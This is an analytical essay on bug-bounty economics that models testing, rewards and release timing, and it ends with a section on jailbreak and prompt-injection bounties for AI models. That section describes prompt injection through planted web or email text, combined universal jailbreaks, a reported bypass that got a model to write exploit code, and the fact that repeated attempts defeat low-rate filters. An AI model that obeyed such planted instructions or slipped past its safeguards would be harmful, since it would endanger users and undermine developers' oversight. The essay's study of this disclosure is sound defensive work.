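In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern among hunters in 35 public bounties on HackerOne, using data up to February 2016. Within one bounty, the frequency of a hunter's kth find was proportional to k^(−1.85), so tenth finds were only about 28% as common as fifth finds. A hunter's total reward grew with each find, but not fast enough to make up for this decline. Across all the bounties combined, tenth finds were about 48% as common as fifth finds, so hunters did better by moving between products.

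Maillart and colleagues interpret this as support for Brady's theory. In their view, each hunter has a particular set of skills and soon runs out of new bugs that those skills can find. They may be right, but they had no data on how long anyone spent searching. A hunter who still has plenty of ideas might also leave because bounties on another product pay more for the same hour of work.

A vendor shares its bug hunters with other companies. In Maillart and colleagues' simplest model, each new bounty launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at each existing bounty. The drop was smaller for older bounties. Reports to a typical bounty also declined slowly after its launch. At the average rate of decline, a bounty would receive about three-quarters as many reports in its 24th month as in its 12th, which is close to the fairly constant rate that Walshe and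 Simpson found after the early surge in reports.

Maillart and colleagues conclude that security researchers are complements, not substitutes, and they caution companies against systematically using bounties to recruit. They compare bounty hunters' coverage only with that of other hunters and include no internal testing, so their evidence can't show whether a bounty makes staff more valuable.

Brady's model suggests that it wouldn't. Take a bug that staff have a chance a of finding in each hour and outsiders a chance b. After x hours of staff time and y hours of outside time, it survives with probability e^(−(ax + by)). The chance that one more outside hour finds it is then about:

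b e^(−(ax + by))

Extra outside effort adds less as staff spend more hours testing, because staff may already have found the bug. If staff could never find it, their hours make no difference. The two groups' efforts are therefore substitutes for any bug that both can find, and independent for every other bug. In this model they are never complements, however different the groups' skills.

The two are complements only if work on one side changes a or b by making the other side better at searching. Google seems to want this. It describes finding ways to improve internal testing as a primary goal of Chrome's bounty, according to Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026), and it has brought back a $2,000 bonus for outsiders who contribute new fuzzers. If Google runs an outsider's fuzzer on every new version, the fuzzer could keep finding flaws long after Google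 has paid the bonus.

Outsiders can also add to what staff have already found. Under Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program*, a report of a flaw that Mozilla already knows about may still earn a reward if it helps significantly with the fix, for example by supplying a reliable test case that the internal report lacked. Internal and outside work could plausibly make each other more valuable in these ways, but a stated goal and a reward rule are weak evidence of how much staff gain in practice.

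### Tools, access and reward rules

The differences that Atefi and colleagues found may have little to do with staff's ability to find flaws. Vendors steer hunters away from flaws that internal systems are about to catch. Google pays nothing for flaws in code that has been in Chrome's main branch for less than 48 hours, and it discourages hunting in the earliest builds. It is also unlikely to pay for reports of flaws it would have fixed anyway. Staff, meanwhile, work on new code every day. So outsiders would probably report more flaws in stable releases even if both groups were equally skilled.

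The size of the rewards also affects what outsiders find. Google's rules for Chrome have offered up to $250,000 for the best reports of a sandbox escape, but no more than $10,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker fake part of the browser's interface. In May 2026 Google shifted its rewards towards flaws that automated tools struggle to find, as Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026) reports. A comparison based on later data might well show a larger difference between the flaws found by staff and by outsiders, partly because Google has been rewarding outsiders for finding different ones.

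Mozilla's recent experience is more direct evidence that outside researchers and internal tools can find some of the same flaws. In March 2026, Mozilla extended its internal tools' head start on new flaws from four days to seven, citing an increase in duplicates and cases in which researchers had raced some of those tools to find flaws.

Some of Chromium's internal reports come from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system, rather than from staff. Fuzzers look for crashes, which out-of-bounds errors often cause, so the large share of these errors in the internal reports may reflect what ClusterFuzz is good at finding rather than how Google's engineers think. Separating ClusterFuzz's reports from those of staff would help to show which.

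Outsiders' share of Chromium reports also rose too quickly for skill to be the main explanation, from 39% in 2019 to 60% in 2021. Internal reports fell from 1,908 to 1,130 over the same period, while external ones rose from 1,241 to 1,665. A change in effort, tools or rules seems more likely than a sudden change in either group's skill. One of the outsiders in the study had served on Chrome's security team until 2013 and earned rewards for flaws he reported after leaving, presumably using much the same knowledge.

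The objection doesn't fully explain the difference, because staff and outsiders still reported different mixes of flaws within stable releases, although they might have been using different tools. Atefi and colleagues cite a survey of 25 testers and hackers by Votipka and others, which found important differences in how the two groups search for flaws and develop their skills.

The cheapest remedy depends on why staff miss the flaws. If they lack a tool, buying it may cost less than paying for reports. If they miss flaws in old code because they spend all their time on new code, a manager can change their assignments. The case for paying other people to look is strongest when staff would still miss the flaws if they had the same tools and time.

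### What would settle it

Wang and colleagues had access to Google's internal records, but they still call it a "major open question" whether the high-value bugs from its bounty differ from those that its regular internal processes would have found. Their figures imply that each extra serious report after Google raised its rewards cost the company about $17,100. If its staff would soon have found half of those flaws anyway, Google paid about $34,200 for each flaw that the staff would have missed.

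A vendor could test this without leaving users exposed. It would fix each reported flaw as usual, but give a copy of the product from before the report to internal testers who hadn't seen the report. Internal fuzzers could search the same copy. If the testers and fuzzers found 60 of 100 externally reported flaws within three months, the other 40 would probably be what the bounty had added over that time. An AI developer could run the same test on an old version of a filter to see how much its own testers' findings overlap with those of outsiders.

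The public dataset from Atefi and colleagues allows an easier but weaker check. It records where each report came from and which reports are duplicates, so someone could count how often staff rediscovered a flaw that an outsider had reported first. The count would probably be too low, because staff who can see an existing report have little reason to file another.

Finding out whether internal testing and bug bounties are economic complements requires varying the spending on both. A vendor with many similar products could give some of them more hours of staff testing, some higher bounties, some both and the rest neither. Suppose the extra hours alone uncovered 8 additional serious flaws per product, and the higher bounties alone uncovered 5. If both together uncovered 13, the two kinds of spending would be independent. A total of 10 would make them substitutes, and 16 would make them complements.

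Google's 2024 increase in bug bounty rewards was only a partial experiment, because it changed what outsiders earned but wasn't designed to vary staff hours. Google could still check whether its staff then found more serious flaws per hour in the products with higher rewards than in its other products. It would need records of the hours staff spent searching each product and the severity and date of every flaw they found.

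## How a bounty changes the value of testing before release

Without an experiment of that kind, economic theory is the best guide to how internal testing and bounties affect each other. A model can show which assumptions imply that a bounty makes testing more valuable and which imply that it makes testing less valuable, but it can't show what vendors actually do.

### Releasing early and fixing later

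Vendors had to decide when to stop testing before bug bounties existed in their current form. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a firm that can release a buggy product early and invest in repairing it afterwards. A patch costs money to write but almost nothing to copy, so a $100,000 patch costs $100 per customer for a thousand customers and ten cents each for a million. Delaying the release by a month, however, holds up a million people instead of a thousand. A larger market therefore gives a vendor more reason to release early with more bugs and patch them later. A carmaker gets no such advantage from a large market, because it has to repair every car.

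In Arora and colleagues' model, a monopolist vendor releases later than would be best for society, and with fewer bugs. A 2003 version of the paper adds a competitor. The firm with the more valuable product then releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and invests more in patches.

Finding bugs can also continue after release. *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* (Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob, 2012) studied custom-built business software whose developer keeps testing for a while after the customer starts using it. This developer does best to release earlier than one that stops testing at release, and its product has more undetected bugs on release day. Even so, the customer can expect fewer failures and the total cost is lower, presumably because testers find many of the bugs before the customer runs into them.

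A bounty is another way to keep searching for flaws after release. But a security flaw differs somewhat from an ordinary bug, because some people look for it in order to exploit it. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models the race between those people and the ones who would report it.

### The race for a severe flaw

The vendor moves first in this model. It chooses a release date, t, and announces its rewards. Two quantities depend on the date:

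- R(t) is the total value the vendor expects from the launch. It falls with delay, and each further month costs more than the one before.
- K_s(t) is the chance that a severe flaw remains after testing. It also falls with time, but each further month of testing reduces it by less.

After the release, n ethical hackers and m attackers look for the flaw, and only the first to find it gains anything. An ethical hacker gets the bounty, p, and a gain in reputation worth r. An attacker gets W, the expected proceeds from ransom, stolen data or selling the flaw. Searching twice as hard costs four times as much, and the constants c_w and c_b set how expensive it is for ethical hackers and attackers. Everyone then picks the effort that gives the best return:

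ethical hacker's effort = K_s(r + p) / [(n + m)c_w]

attacker's effort = K_s W / [(n + m)c_b]

So hackers search harder when a flaw is more likely to be there and when finding it pays more, and each of them searches less hard in a larger crowd. The chance that one of the ethical hackers wins the race is:

n/(n + m) × [1 + mK_s/((n + m)(n + m − 1)) × ((r + p)/c_w − W/c_b)]

The fraction at the front is the ethical hackers' share of all the people searching. The term in brackets raises or lowers this share depending on which group has more to gain relative to its costs.

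If attackers win, the vendor suffers a breach that costs it L. If ethical hackers win, it pays p. Its expected cost is therefore K_s multiplied by the sum of each outcome's chance times its price, and the bounty that makes this cost smallest is:

p = ½[L + (c_w/c_b)W − r] − ½ × (m + n)(m + n − 1)/m × c_w/K_s

The first half of the formula covers what a breach would cost the vendor and what public credit for a find is worth to the people who report flaws. The best bounty rises by $5,000 if a breach would cost another $10,000 and falls by $5,000 if credit becomes worth another $10,000, although a vendor may have to spend money to make that credit worth having.

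A smaller bounty makes sense when a flaw is unlikely to remain after testing. Hackers who expect to find nothing won't search much harder for a larger reward, but the vendor would have to pay that larger reward even to someone who would have reported the flaw anyway, as happened when Google raised its rewards in 2024.

Gal-Or and colleagues also include minor bugs, which attackers ignore. The best reward for a minor bug is half the expected cost of leaving it for users to discover.

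### A worked example

Suppose two ethical hackers and two attackers are searching for bugs. A breach would cost the vendor $1 million and earn the attacker $200,000. Credit for reporting a bug is worth $50,000 to an ethical hacker. The cost of searching is the same for both groups (c_w = c_b = $50,000). These values are invented, and the example ignores minor bugs.

If there is a 50% chance that a severe flaw remains, the best bounty is ½(1,000 + 200 − 50) − ½ × 6 × 50/0.5 = 275, in thousands of dollars. If more testing cuts that chance to 25%, the same calculation gives −25, so the vendor shouldn't offer a bounty.

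| Amounts in thousands of dollars | 50% risk, no bounty | 50% risk, bounty of 275 | 25% risk, no bounty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ethical hackers find the flaw first | 37.5% | 60.4% | 43.8% |
| Attackers find the flaw first | 62.5% | 39.6% | 56.3% |
| Overall chance of a breach | 31.3% | 19.8% | 14.1% |
| Expected breach loss | 312.5 | 197.9 | 140.6 |
| Expected bounty payment | 0 | 83.1 | 0 |
| **Total expected cost** | **312.5** | **281.0** | **140.6** |

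At the higher risk, the bounty reduces the vendor's expected cost by $31,500. It cuts the expected breach loss by much more than that, but most of the difference goes to the hackers. At the lower risk, even a $50,000 bounty would increase the vendor's total cost, from $140,600 to $141,100, while raising the ethical hackers' chance of winning from 43.8% to 45.8%.

As the second column also shows, a bounty reduces the value of testing because it already removes some of the loss that testing would prevent. Halving the risk saves the vendor $171,900 if it has no bounty, but only $140,400 if it would otherwise run one.

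Gal-Or and colleagues show that a bounty is worth offering only when W/c_b − r/c_w falls within a certain range. This difference measures how much more attackers have to gain than ethical hackers have from credit alone. In the example, it is 4 − 1 = 3. The range is −8 to 32 at 50% risk and 4 to 44 at 25% risk. Below the range, the reward costs more than it saves. Above it, attackers have so much to gain that ethical hackers would have no chance even with the best bounty the vendor could justify.

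They suggest that vendors can make a bounty more feasible by testing more before release. That works near the top of the range, because the top rises as risk falls. But the bottom rises too, and in this example the extra testing stops a bounty from being worthwhile.

Apple doubled its top reward while saying its defences had made attacks much harder to develop, which doesn't fit the prediction that bounties should shrink as products get safer. The model is consistent with this if rarer flaws are worth more to attackers. If the attacker's gain rose from $200,000 to $400,000 as the risk halved to 25%, the best bounty would be $75,000. Gal-Or and colleagues allow for this, but they treat the attacker's gain as given and don't work out how it depends on scarcity.

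### How the bounty brings the release forward

Suppose the testing needed to halve the risk would cost $150,000 in salaries and lost sales. A vendor with no bounty should do the testing, because it would save $171,900. A vendor that can offer a bounty should release the product now, because the testing would save only $140,400.

Gal-Or and colleagues prove the general version. Whenever a bounty is worth offering in their baseline model, the vendor's best release date is earlier than it would be without one. The bounty's contribution to profit, leaving out minor bugs and any cost from uncoordinated disclosure, is:

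mnK_s²p² / [(n + m − 1)(n + m)²c_w]

Testing reduces K_s and therefore the best bounty, so this contribution shrinks with every month of delay. The vendor therefore gives up more by waiting than it did before. How much earlier it releases depends on R(t). If customers would be almost as willing to buy the product three months later, releasing early gains little and the effect may disappear.

In this example, users might bear some of the cost of the earlier release. Choosing the bounty over more testing lowers the vendor's total cost from $290,600 to $281,000 but raises the chance of a breach from 14.1% to 19.8%. If each breach also costs users more than about $168,000 that the vendor doesn't cover, the combined cost to the vendor and its users rises. A vendor that counted those losses as its own would have reason to test more, offer a larger bounty, or both.

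The harm comes when the vendor stops testing because it has a bounty, not from the bounty itself. If the vendor had released the product immediately in any case, the bounty would have cut the chance of a breach from 31.3% to 19.8%.

Gal-Or and colleagues describe this result as a conditional implication of the model, and they don't recommend that firms test less. Their model maximizes the vendor's profit, and they leave users' losses to future work.

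### A complement that makes testing less valuable

So it is surprising that Gal-Or and colleagues also call internal testing and bounties "complementary in levels". They seem to mean that a vendor can do best with some of each. If a shorter round of testing reduced the risk in the example from 50% to 40%, the best bounty would be $200,000.

| Expected cost, in thousands of dollars | No bounty | Best bounty |
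|---|---:|---:|
| No extra testing (50% risk) | 312.5 | 281.0 |
| Extra testing (40% risk) | 240.0 | 229.3 |

The vendor's expected cost, excluding the price of the extra testing, is lowest when it uses both the testing and a bounty. But each saves less when the other is present. The testing saves $72,500 without a bounty and $51,700 with one. The bounty saves $31,500 without the extra testing and $10,700 with it. This makes them substitutes by the usual economic definition, so calling them "complementary" in this model is not a reason to increase both budgets together. If the extra testing cost $60,000, it would be worth buying only without a bounty.

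Testing and bounties could be complements in a more demanding sense for reasons outside the baseline model. An untested product might bring in a hundred reports a week when the vendor has staff to check twenty. Removing the easy flaws before release would let the triage team reach the serious reports sooner, which would make each dollar of rewards more effective. Gal-Or and colleagues make a similar point, that the benefits of a bounty depend on how well the vendor can process reports. But they don't model how testing affects the number of reports, so how often this effect outweighs the substitution between testing and bounties remains an open question.

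### Slow fixes and flaws nobody finds

In the baseline model, the danger ends as soon as an ethical hacker reports the flaw. In practice, fixes take longer, averaging 81 days for flaws in Chromium's stable releases, and attackers can still use a flaw until it is fixed. *How to Make My Bug Bounty Cost-Effective*, which presents another game-theory model, also treats extra risk after discovery as one of the drawbacks of a bounty.

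Suppose the delay in patching leaves the vendor with an expected loss of $100,000 on every flaw an ethical hacker reports, with or without a bounty. In the worked example at 50% risk, this lowers the best bounty from $275,000 to $225,000 and its benefit from $31,500 to about $21,100. Gal-Or and colleagues add a similar cost in a supplement to their paper and find that slow patching can even reverse the effect on the release date.

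The cost of handling reports further weakens the case for a bounty. Gal-Or and colleagues note that a fixed cost of running the program doesn't change the best bounty but can make the program not worth having. In the example, any fixed cost above $31,500 would do that. One employee to read reports would cost almost five times as much, at the $150,000 a year that Finifter and colleagues assumed. A large vendor can spread that salary over many flaws, but a small one may not be able to.

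A fix also has to be safe to install. Gal-Or and colleagues expect AI to speed up the drafting of patches, but note that complex or regulated systems usually still need human review and testing for side effects. An AI developer also may not be able to repair a jailbreak as cleanly as a software bug.

The assumption that each flaw has only one winner is harder to defend. Gal-Or and colleagues argue that an attack usually alerts the vendor, which then closes the flaw to other attackers. They acknowledge exceptions, and a serious one is an attacker who steals data unnoticed for months. In that case, a single loss of L may greatly understate the damage. A later report from an ethical hacker is also still worth paying for, even though in the model the race is already over.

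In the model, the two groups' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so somebody finds every severe flaw that remains. In reality, a Chrome flaw can remain in the code for 13 years. If nobody would ever find half of the remaining flaws in the worked example, the 50% risk is effectively 25%, and the bounty is no longer worthwhile. A vendor will tend to pay too much if it estimates K_s from the number of flaws it thinks are left rather than the number someone is likely to find.

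The model also applies only if ethical hackers and attackers are looking for the same flaw. Chromium's low rediscovery rates, even if they are underestimates, suggest that many flaws were reported when no one else was close to finding them. For those flaws, a larger reward does little to keep an attacker from getting there first.

Finally, the calculation assumes there is only one severe flaw to find. The vendors in the earlier evidence receive serious reports every month, so one report hardly ends the contest. The calculation might apply to each flaw in turn if the flaws are independent, but hackers and triage staff have to divide their time among them.

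### How many experts to invite

A vendor with a private bounty also chooses how many people may take part. Gal-Or and colleagues give this formula for the best number of ethical hackers when there are m attackers:

n = [√(9m² − 10m + 1) − (m − 1)] / 4

With ten attackers, it gives 4.8, or about five experts. The result is always smaller than the number of attackers, and is close to half that number when there are many. Their explanation is that only the first person to report the flaw gets the reward, so each extra participant lowers everyone else's chance of winning, and everyone searches less hard. A smaller group also sends fewer duplicate reports.

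The explanation is true of each expert but not of the group. Under the model's effort formula, with ten attackers and a fixed reward, going from five experts to twenty halves each expert's effort but doubles their total effort, because there are four times as many of them.

The formula also conflicts with the worked example. For two attackers it gives 0.8, which suggests inviting at most one expert. But when the vendor sets the best bounty for each number of experts, the model's cost equation gives an expected cost of $281,000 with two experts and about $243,000 with three. The formula matches a narrower calculation, which holds the reward fixed and finds the number of experts that maximizes the bounty's benefit compared with having the same experts and no bounty. It leaves out that each additional expert makes the attackers less likely to win the race, even when there is no reward.

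*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), which extends the model to cover platforms' anti-spam rules, also finds that with ten attackers and no triage costs, cutting the number of experts from about 26 to 9 makes the vendor worse off. Five experts for ten attackers is therefore better treated as Gal-Or and colleagues' claim than as a rule for sizing a program.

A small private bounty still has advantages, such as less time spent checking reports and less risk in sharing an unfinished product. But a fixed group of five may run out of ideas quickly, since Maillart and colleagues found a limit on how many bugs each researcher discovers in one program. A vendor could keep the group small and replace some members every few months, which would bring in new skills without adding many duplicate reports.

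### When a reward turns attackers into reporters

Gal-Or and colleagues assume that each person's motives are fixed, so no reward can persuade an attacker to report a flaw. Zhou and Hui (2026) drop that assumption in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*. In their model, hackers differ in how much they could gain by misusing a flaw, and a hacker who finds one will report it if the reward is at least as large as that gain.

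A bounty can then help the firm in two ways. It brings in people who wouldn't have searched at all, and it wins over some who would have attacked. The second benefit can make a bounty worthwhile even if outsiders are worse than staff at finding flaws. One sufficient condition is that a group of potential attackers is large enough for:

(number in the group / number who would gain that much or less) × the firm's loss ≥ the group's gain from an attack

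Suppose that a breach would cost the firm $1 million, and that 20 hackers could each gain $50,000 from one. If 80 other hackers would gain less, the left-hand side of the condition is $200,000, and the firm should offer a bounty. If instead 480 others would gain less, the left-hand side is $40,000, and the condition no longer guarantees that a bounty pays. The firm has to offer everyone the same reward, so a reward large enough to win over the 20 also attracts many people who were never a threat.

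Zhou and Hui use this to explain why firms can seem to pay too little. Uber once paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, although its public bounty listed a top reward of $10,000. Offering everybody $100,000 could have been much more expensive. Zhou and Hui suggest paying different amounts for different kinds of reports, as Apple did in 2019 when it capped rewards for a basic demonstration at half the maximum for a working attack.

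They also let the firm's staff search for the flaw at the same time as the hackers, and they reach the same conclusion about substitution as Gal-Or and colleagues. A bounty gives the firm two reasons to cut its in-house work. With more outsiders searching, staff are less likely to find the flaw first. And when an outsider finds it first, the firm may pay a reward instead of suffering a breach.

Even so, Zhou and Hui prove that a bounty always makes the system more secure in their model. In one of their illustrations, two hackers could each gain $210,000 from misusing a flaw, twenty could each gain $150,000, the firm would lose $210,000, and the bounty is $150,000. If no other hackers are searching, their formulas imply that the bounty leads the firm to cut its own effort by about 17%. The chance that someone misuses the flaw still falls from about 71% to 58%, because the twenty now report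 what they find. The two remaining attackers search slightly harder because the firm competes with them less.

In the earlier example with the $150,000 round of testing, the bounty made a breach more likely. The models differ in several ways that could account for this:

| | Gal-Or and colleagues | Zhou and Hui |
|---|---|---|
| **When staff search** | Before release | At the same time as outside hackers |
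| **Can a reward win over an attacker?** | No | Yes |
| **Can a flaw stay hidden?** | No | Yes |
| **Does the firm gain from releasing early?** | Yes | The model has no release date |
| **In-house work with a bounty** | Less, because release comes earlier | Less |
| **Chance of an attack with a bounty** | Depends on how much testing the vendor drops | Lower |

The release date is probably the most important difference between the firm in Zhou and Hui's model and a vendor deciding when to launch. When Zhou and Hui's firm cuts back on testing, it saves only the cost of that work, and it has a reason to keep searching because it doesn't have to pay a bounty for any flaw its staff find first. The vendor can also gain sales by stopping early, so Zhou and Hui's guarantee of better security may not hold for it.

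In Zhou and Hui's model, the firm's best choice isn't always best for society. The firm never offers more than the socially best reward, and often offers less, because it ignores the benefit to the hackers it pays. A firm that is good at finding flaws does too little in-house work because it ignores the effort it could save outsiders, while a firm that is bad at it does too much, partly to avoid paying rewards. Zhou and Hui therefore favour penalties for breaches at capable firms and subsidies for bounties at less capable ones. They warn that a uniform penalty could push a less capable firm to do even more in-house work that outsiders would do at lower cost.

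The guarantee can also fail when a company offers a bounty for software it didn't write. Zhou, Ma and Feng (2023), in *An economic analysis of third-party software reliability improvement*, modelled a platform that launches a bounty for another vendor's product. The platform and the vendor sometimes disagree about whether to take part, depending on the expected loss from a breach and on how efficiently the vendor can improve its own product. Under some conditions the bounty makes the software less reliable overall and leaves users worse off.

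## Whether a jailbreak can be bought and fixed like a software bug

Economic models of bounties assume that each flaw is a single thing that a vendor can pay someone to find and then fix. When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, it decided that jailbreaks didn't fit this description. The program offered $200 to $20,000 for security flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). But OpenAI's page on Bugcrowd, the platform that ran the program, excluded issues with the content of a model's prompts and responses unless they also had a security impact that OpenAI could verify directly. OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It asked people to report them through a separate form.

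OpenAI's reason covers only the first two of the premises below. Applying the software evidence to jailbreaks requires all five:

1. A jailbreak is a separate item that a developer can count and price.
2. A fix closes it.
3. The developer can check a report cheaply.
4. The fix reaches every user.
5. Reporting the jailbreak doesn't itself spread the danger.

Software flaws satisfy these premises only roughly, so the question is how much worse jailbreaks do on each.

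### Ordinary bugs and hijacked agents

Many flaws in AI products aren't jailbreaks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

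Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and found more than a dozen weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the products, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers, the automated filters that judge whether a request or reply is harmful. This roughly matches the difference between jailbreaks and software bugs that OpenAI described in 2023.

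Prompt injection falls between a jailbreak and an ordinary software bug. An attacker plants instructions in a web page or email, and an AI agent that reads the text on a user's behalf follows them. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is trying to get past the safeguards. The public bounty OpenAI launched in March accepts prompt injections that work at least 50% of the time but excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). Prompt injection is easier to check than a jailbreak, because the agent either leaked a private file or didn't. The developer can also limit what the agent may do without asking.

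The repair may still be incomplete. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs typed text as a database command. Programmers stop SQL injection by keeping data separate from instructions. Language models can't separate the two, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable, according to Security On Screen's *Mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches, NCSC warns*.

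### What counts as one jailbreak

In software, two crash reports usually describe the same flaw if one code change stops both crashes. A jailbreak has no faulty line of code to fix, so if two pupils get a quiz answer out of the homework helper with slightly different wordings, the developer could reasonably count one jailbreak or two.

The number of jailbreaks found can depend heavily on whether each successful attempt or each method is counted. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that AISI made 1.8 million attempts to get past the safeguards of 22 models and recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a success rate of about 3.4%. Many of those successes presumably came from the same methods, so a developer that paid for each one would pay for the same weakness repeatedly.

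Counting jailbreaks by method is better, but methods can be combined. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Ten techniques can be combined into 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. If every combination worked and earned $10,000, the developer would owe $1.65 million, even though all of them might exploit the same underlying weakness.

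Paying only for universal jailbreaks solves part of this problem. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted researchers receive a fixed set of harmful biological questions, and Anthropic pays for a novel method that gets detailed answers across them. Researchers therefore gain little from collecting wordings that each unlock only one answer, and they have a reason to look for the general weaknesses that the developer most needs to know about.

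Someone still has to decide whether a method is "novel", and for combinations of known techniques the decision may be close to arbitrary. The test also leaves out narrow jailbreaks, even though a method that unlocks a single very dangerous answer could matter more than one that unlocks twenty vague ones. Redefining the unit addresses only the "discrete" half of OpenAI's objection, since a universal jailbreak may be no easier to fix.

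Pricing has its own difficulty. Software vendors have had a common severity score, CVSS, for two decades, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers what AI developers could learn from it. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
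- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores would be. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour scores zero today.

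A jailbreak can lose all its value without anyone fixing it, because weaker tools become able to provide the same help. That loss of value makes sense if rewards are meant to reflect harm, but it makes this year's cost per serious jailbreak hard to compare with last year's. The kind of records that help a software vendor decide where to spend its next $200,000 would go out of date faster for an AI developer.

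### What a repair does

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of one jailbreak fix. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

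Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then as minor. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had obvious reasons to play the finding down, though it says CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

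Anthropic announced this 18 days after the export order, and Google took 22 days to fix Micky's Chrome flaw, so repairing a safeguard isn't necessarily slower than fixing a software bug. But few developers will have as strong a reason to hurry as Anthropic, whose best models were off the market.

The 99% applies to the technique Amazon reported. A classifier learns from examples to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and it may misjudge a variant that looks unlike those examples. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, argues that better data can improve a classifier but that no model generalizes perfectly, so attackers can still exploit its mistakes. Software patches sometimes miss variants too, but a programmer can often read the code and work out which inputs are still dangerous, and nobody can yet do that with a classifier.

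A developer can catch more variants of a jailbreak by making its filter stricter, but the filter then blocks more harmless requests. As a "safety margin", Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The new classifier flagged still more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Wrongly blocking harmless requests can be the largest cost of a repair, and it recurs. If a service receives a million harmless requests a day and a new filter wrongly blocks another 0.2% of them, it blocks 730,000 more a year. Even at ten cents of lost business each, the repair costs $73,000 a year on top of the reward and the engineers' time. A software patch can also break things for users, but the vendor can normally correct that without reopening the flaw.

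Later work can reverse some of this loss. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related "fallbacks", in which a weaker model takes over from Fable 5, by about 85% in its tests. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that improvement came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The new policy allows much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to get in June.

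Google raises an objection similar to OpenAI's, saying that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. CNAS also thinks developers can harden their defences enough to keep successful attacks to a minimum.

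A repair can stop a whole class of jailbreaks and still leave others. By December 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). The value of a jailbreak report therefore depends on how much longer the repair makes the next attacker work. If the repair raises the time a skilled team needs from six hours to seven, the report was worth little, but if it raises the time to sixty hours, the report may have been well worth the bounty, even though the safeguard can still be broken. A developer could estimate the increase by timing two similar teams that haven't seen the report, one attacking the old version and the other the repaired one.

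### Checking a report

OpenAI's 2023 security bounty program accepted or rejected about 75% of submissions within three hours, according to early Bugcrowd data reported by SC Media. Jailbreaks take longer to judge for two reasons.

A model's output is usually partly random, so the same request can be refused once and answered the next time. Software attacks can be unreliable too, as Micky's was. But a jailbreak that rarely works can still be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how AISI's testers have used thousands of automated attempts to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

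If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, a triage team that tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing every attempt fail, and may reject the report as invalid. An attacker who tries it a hundred times will almost certainly succeed at least once. OpenAI's 50% reproducibility threshold for prompt injection makes reports easier to check, but applying it to jailbreaks would exclude methods that a patient attacker could use.

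The same arithmetic applies to repairs. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who tries a hundred times would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. This overstates the danger in practice, because a developer that hosts its model can notice repeated attempts and suspend the account. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic also says that the few replies that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

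The other difficulty is judging the model's answer. A triager can confirm a software bug by watching the exploit open a calculator on the target machine. Jailbreaks that help with hacking are closer to this case, because the triager can run the exploit code on a test machine. But nobody can check instructions for a biological weapon by following them, so a specialist has to read each answer.

Ten questions run five times each produce 50 answers. If a specialist paid $150 an hour spends twenty minutes on each answer, grading one report costs $2,500. If only one report in twenty is valid, the developer spends $50,000 on grading for each jailbreak it rewards, which could easily exceed the reward.

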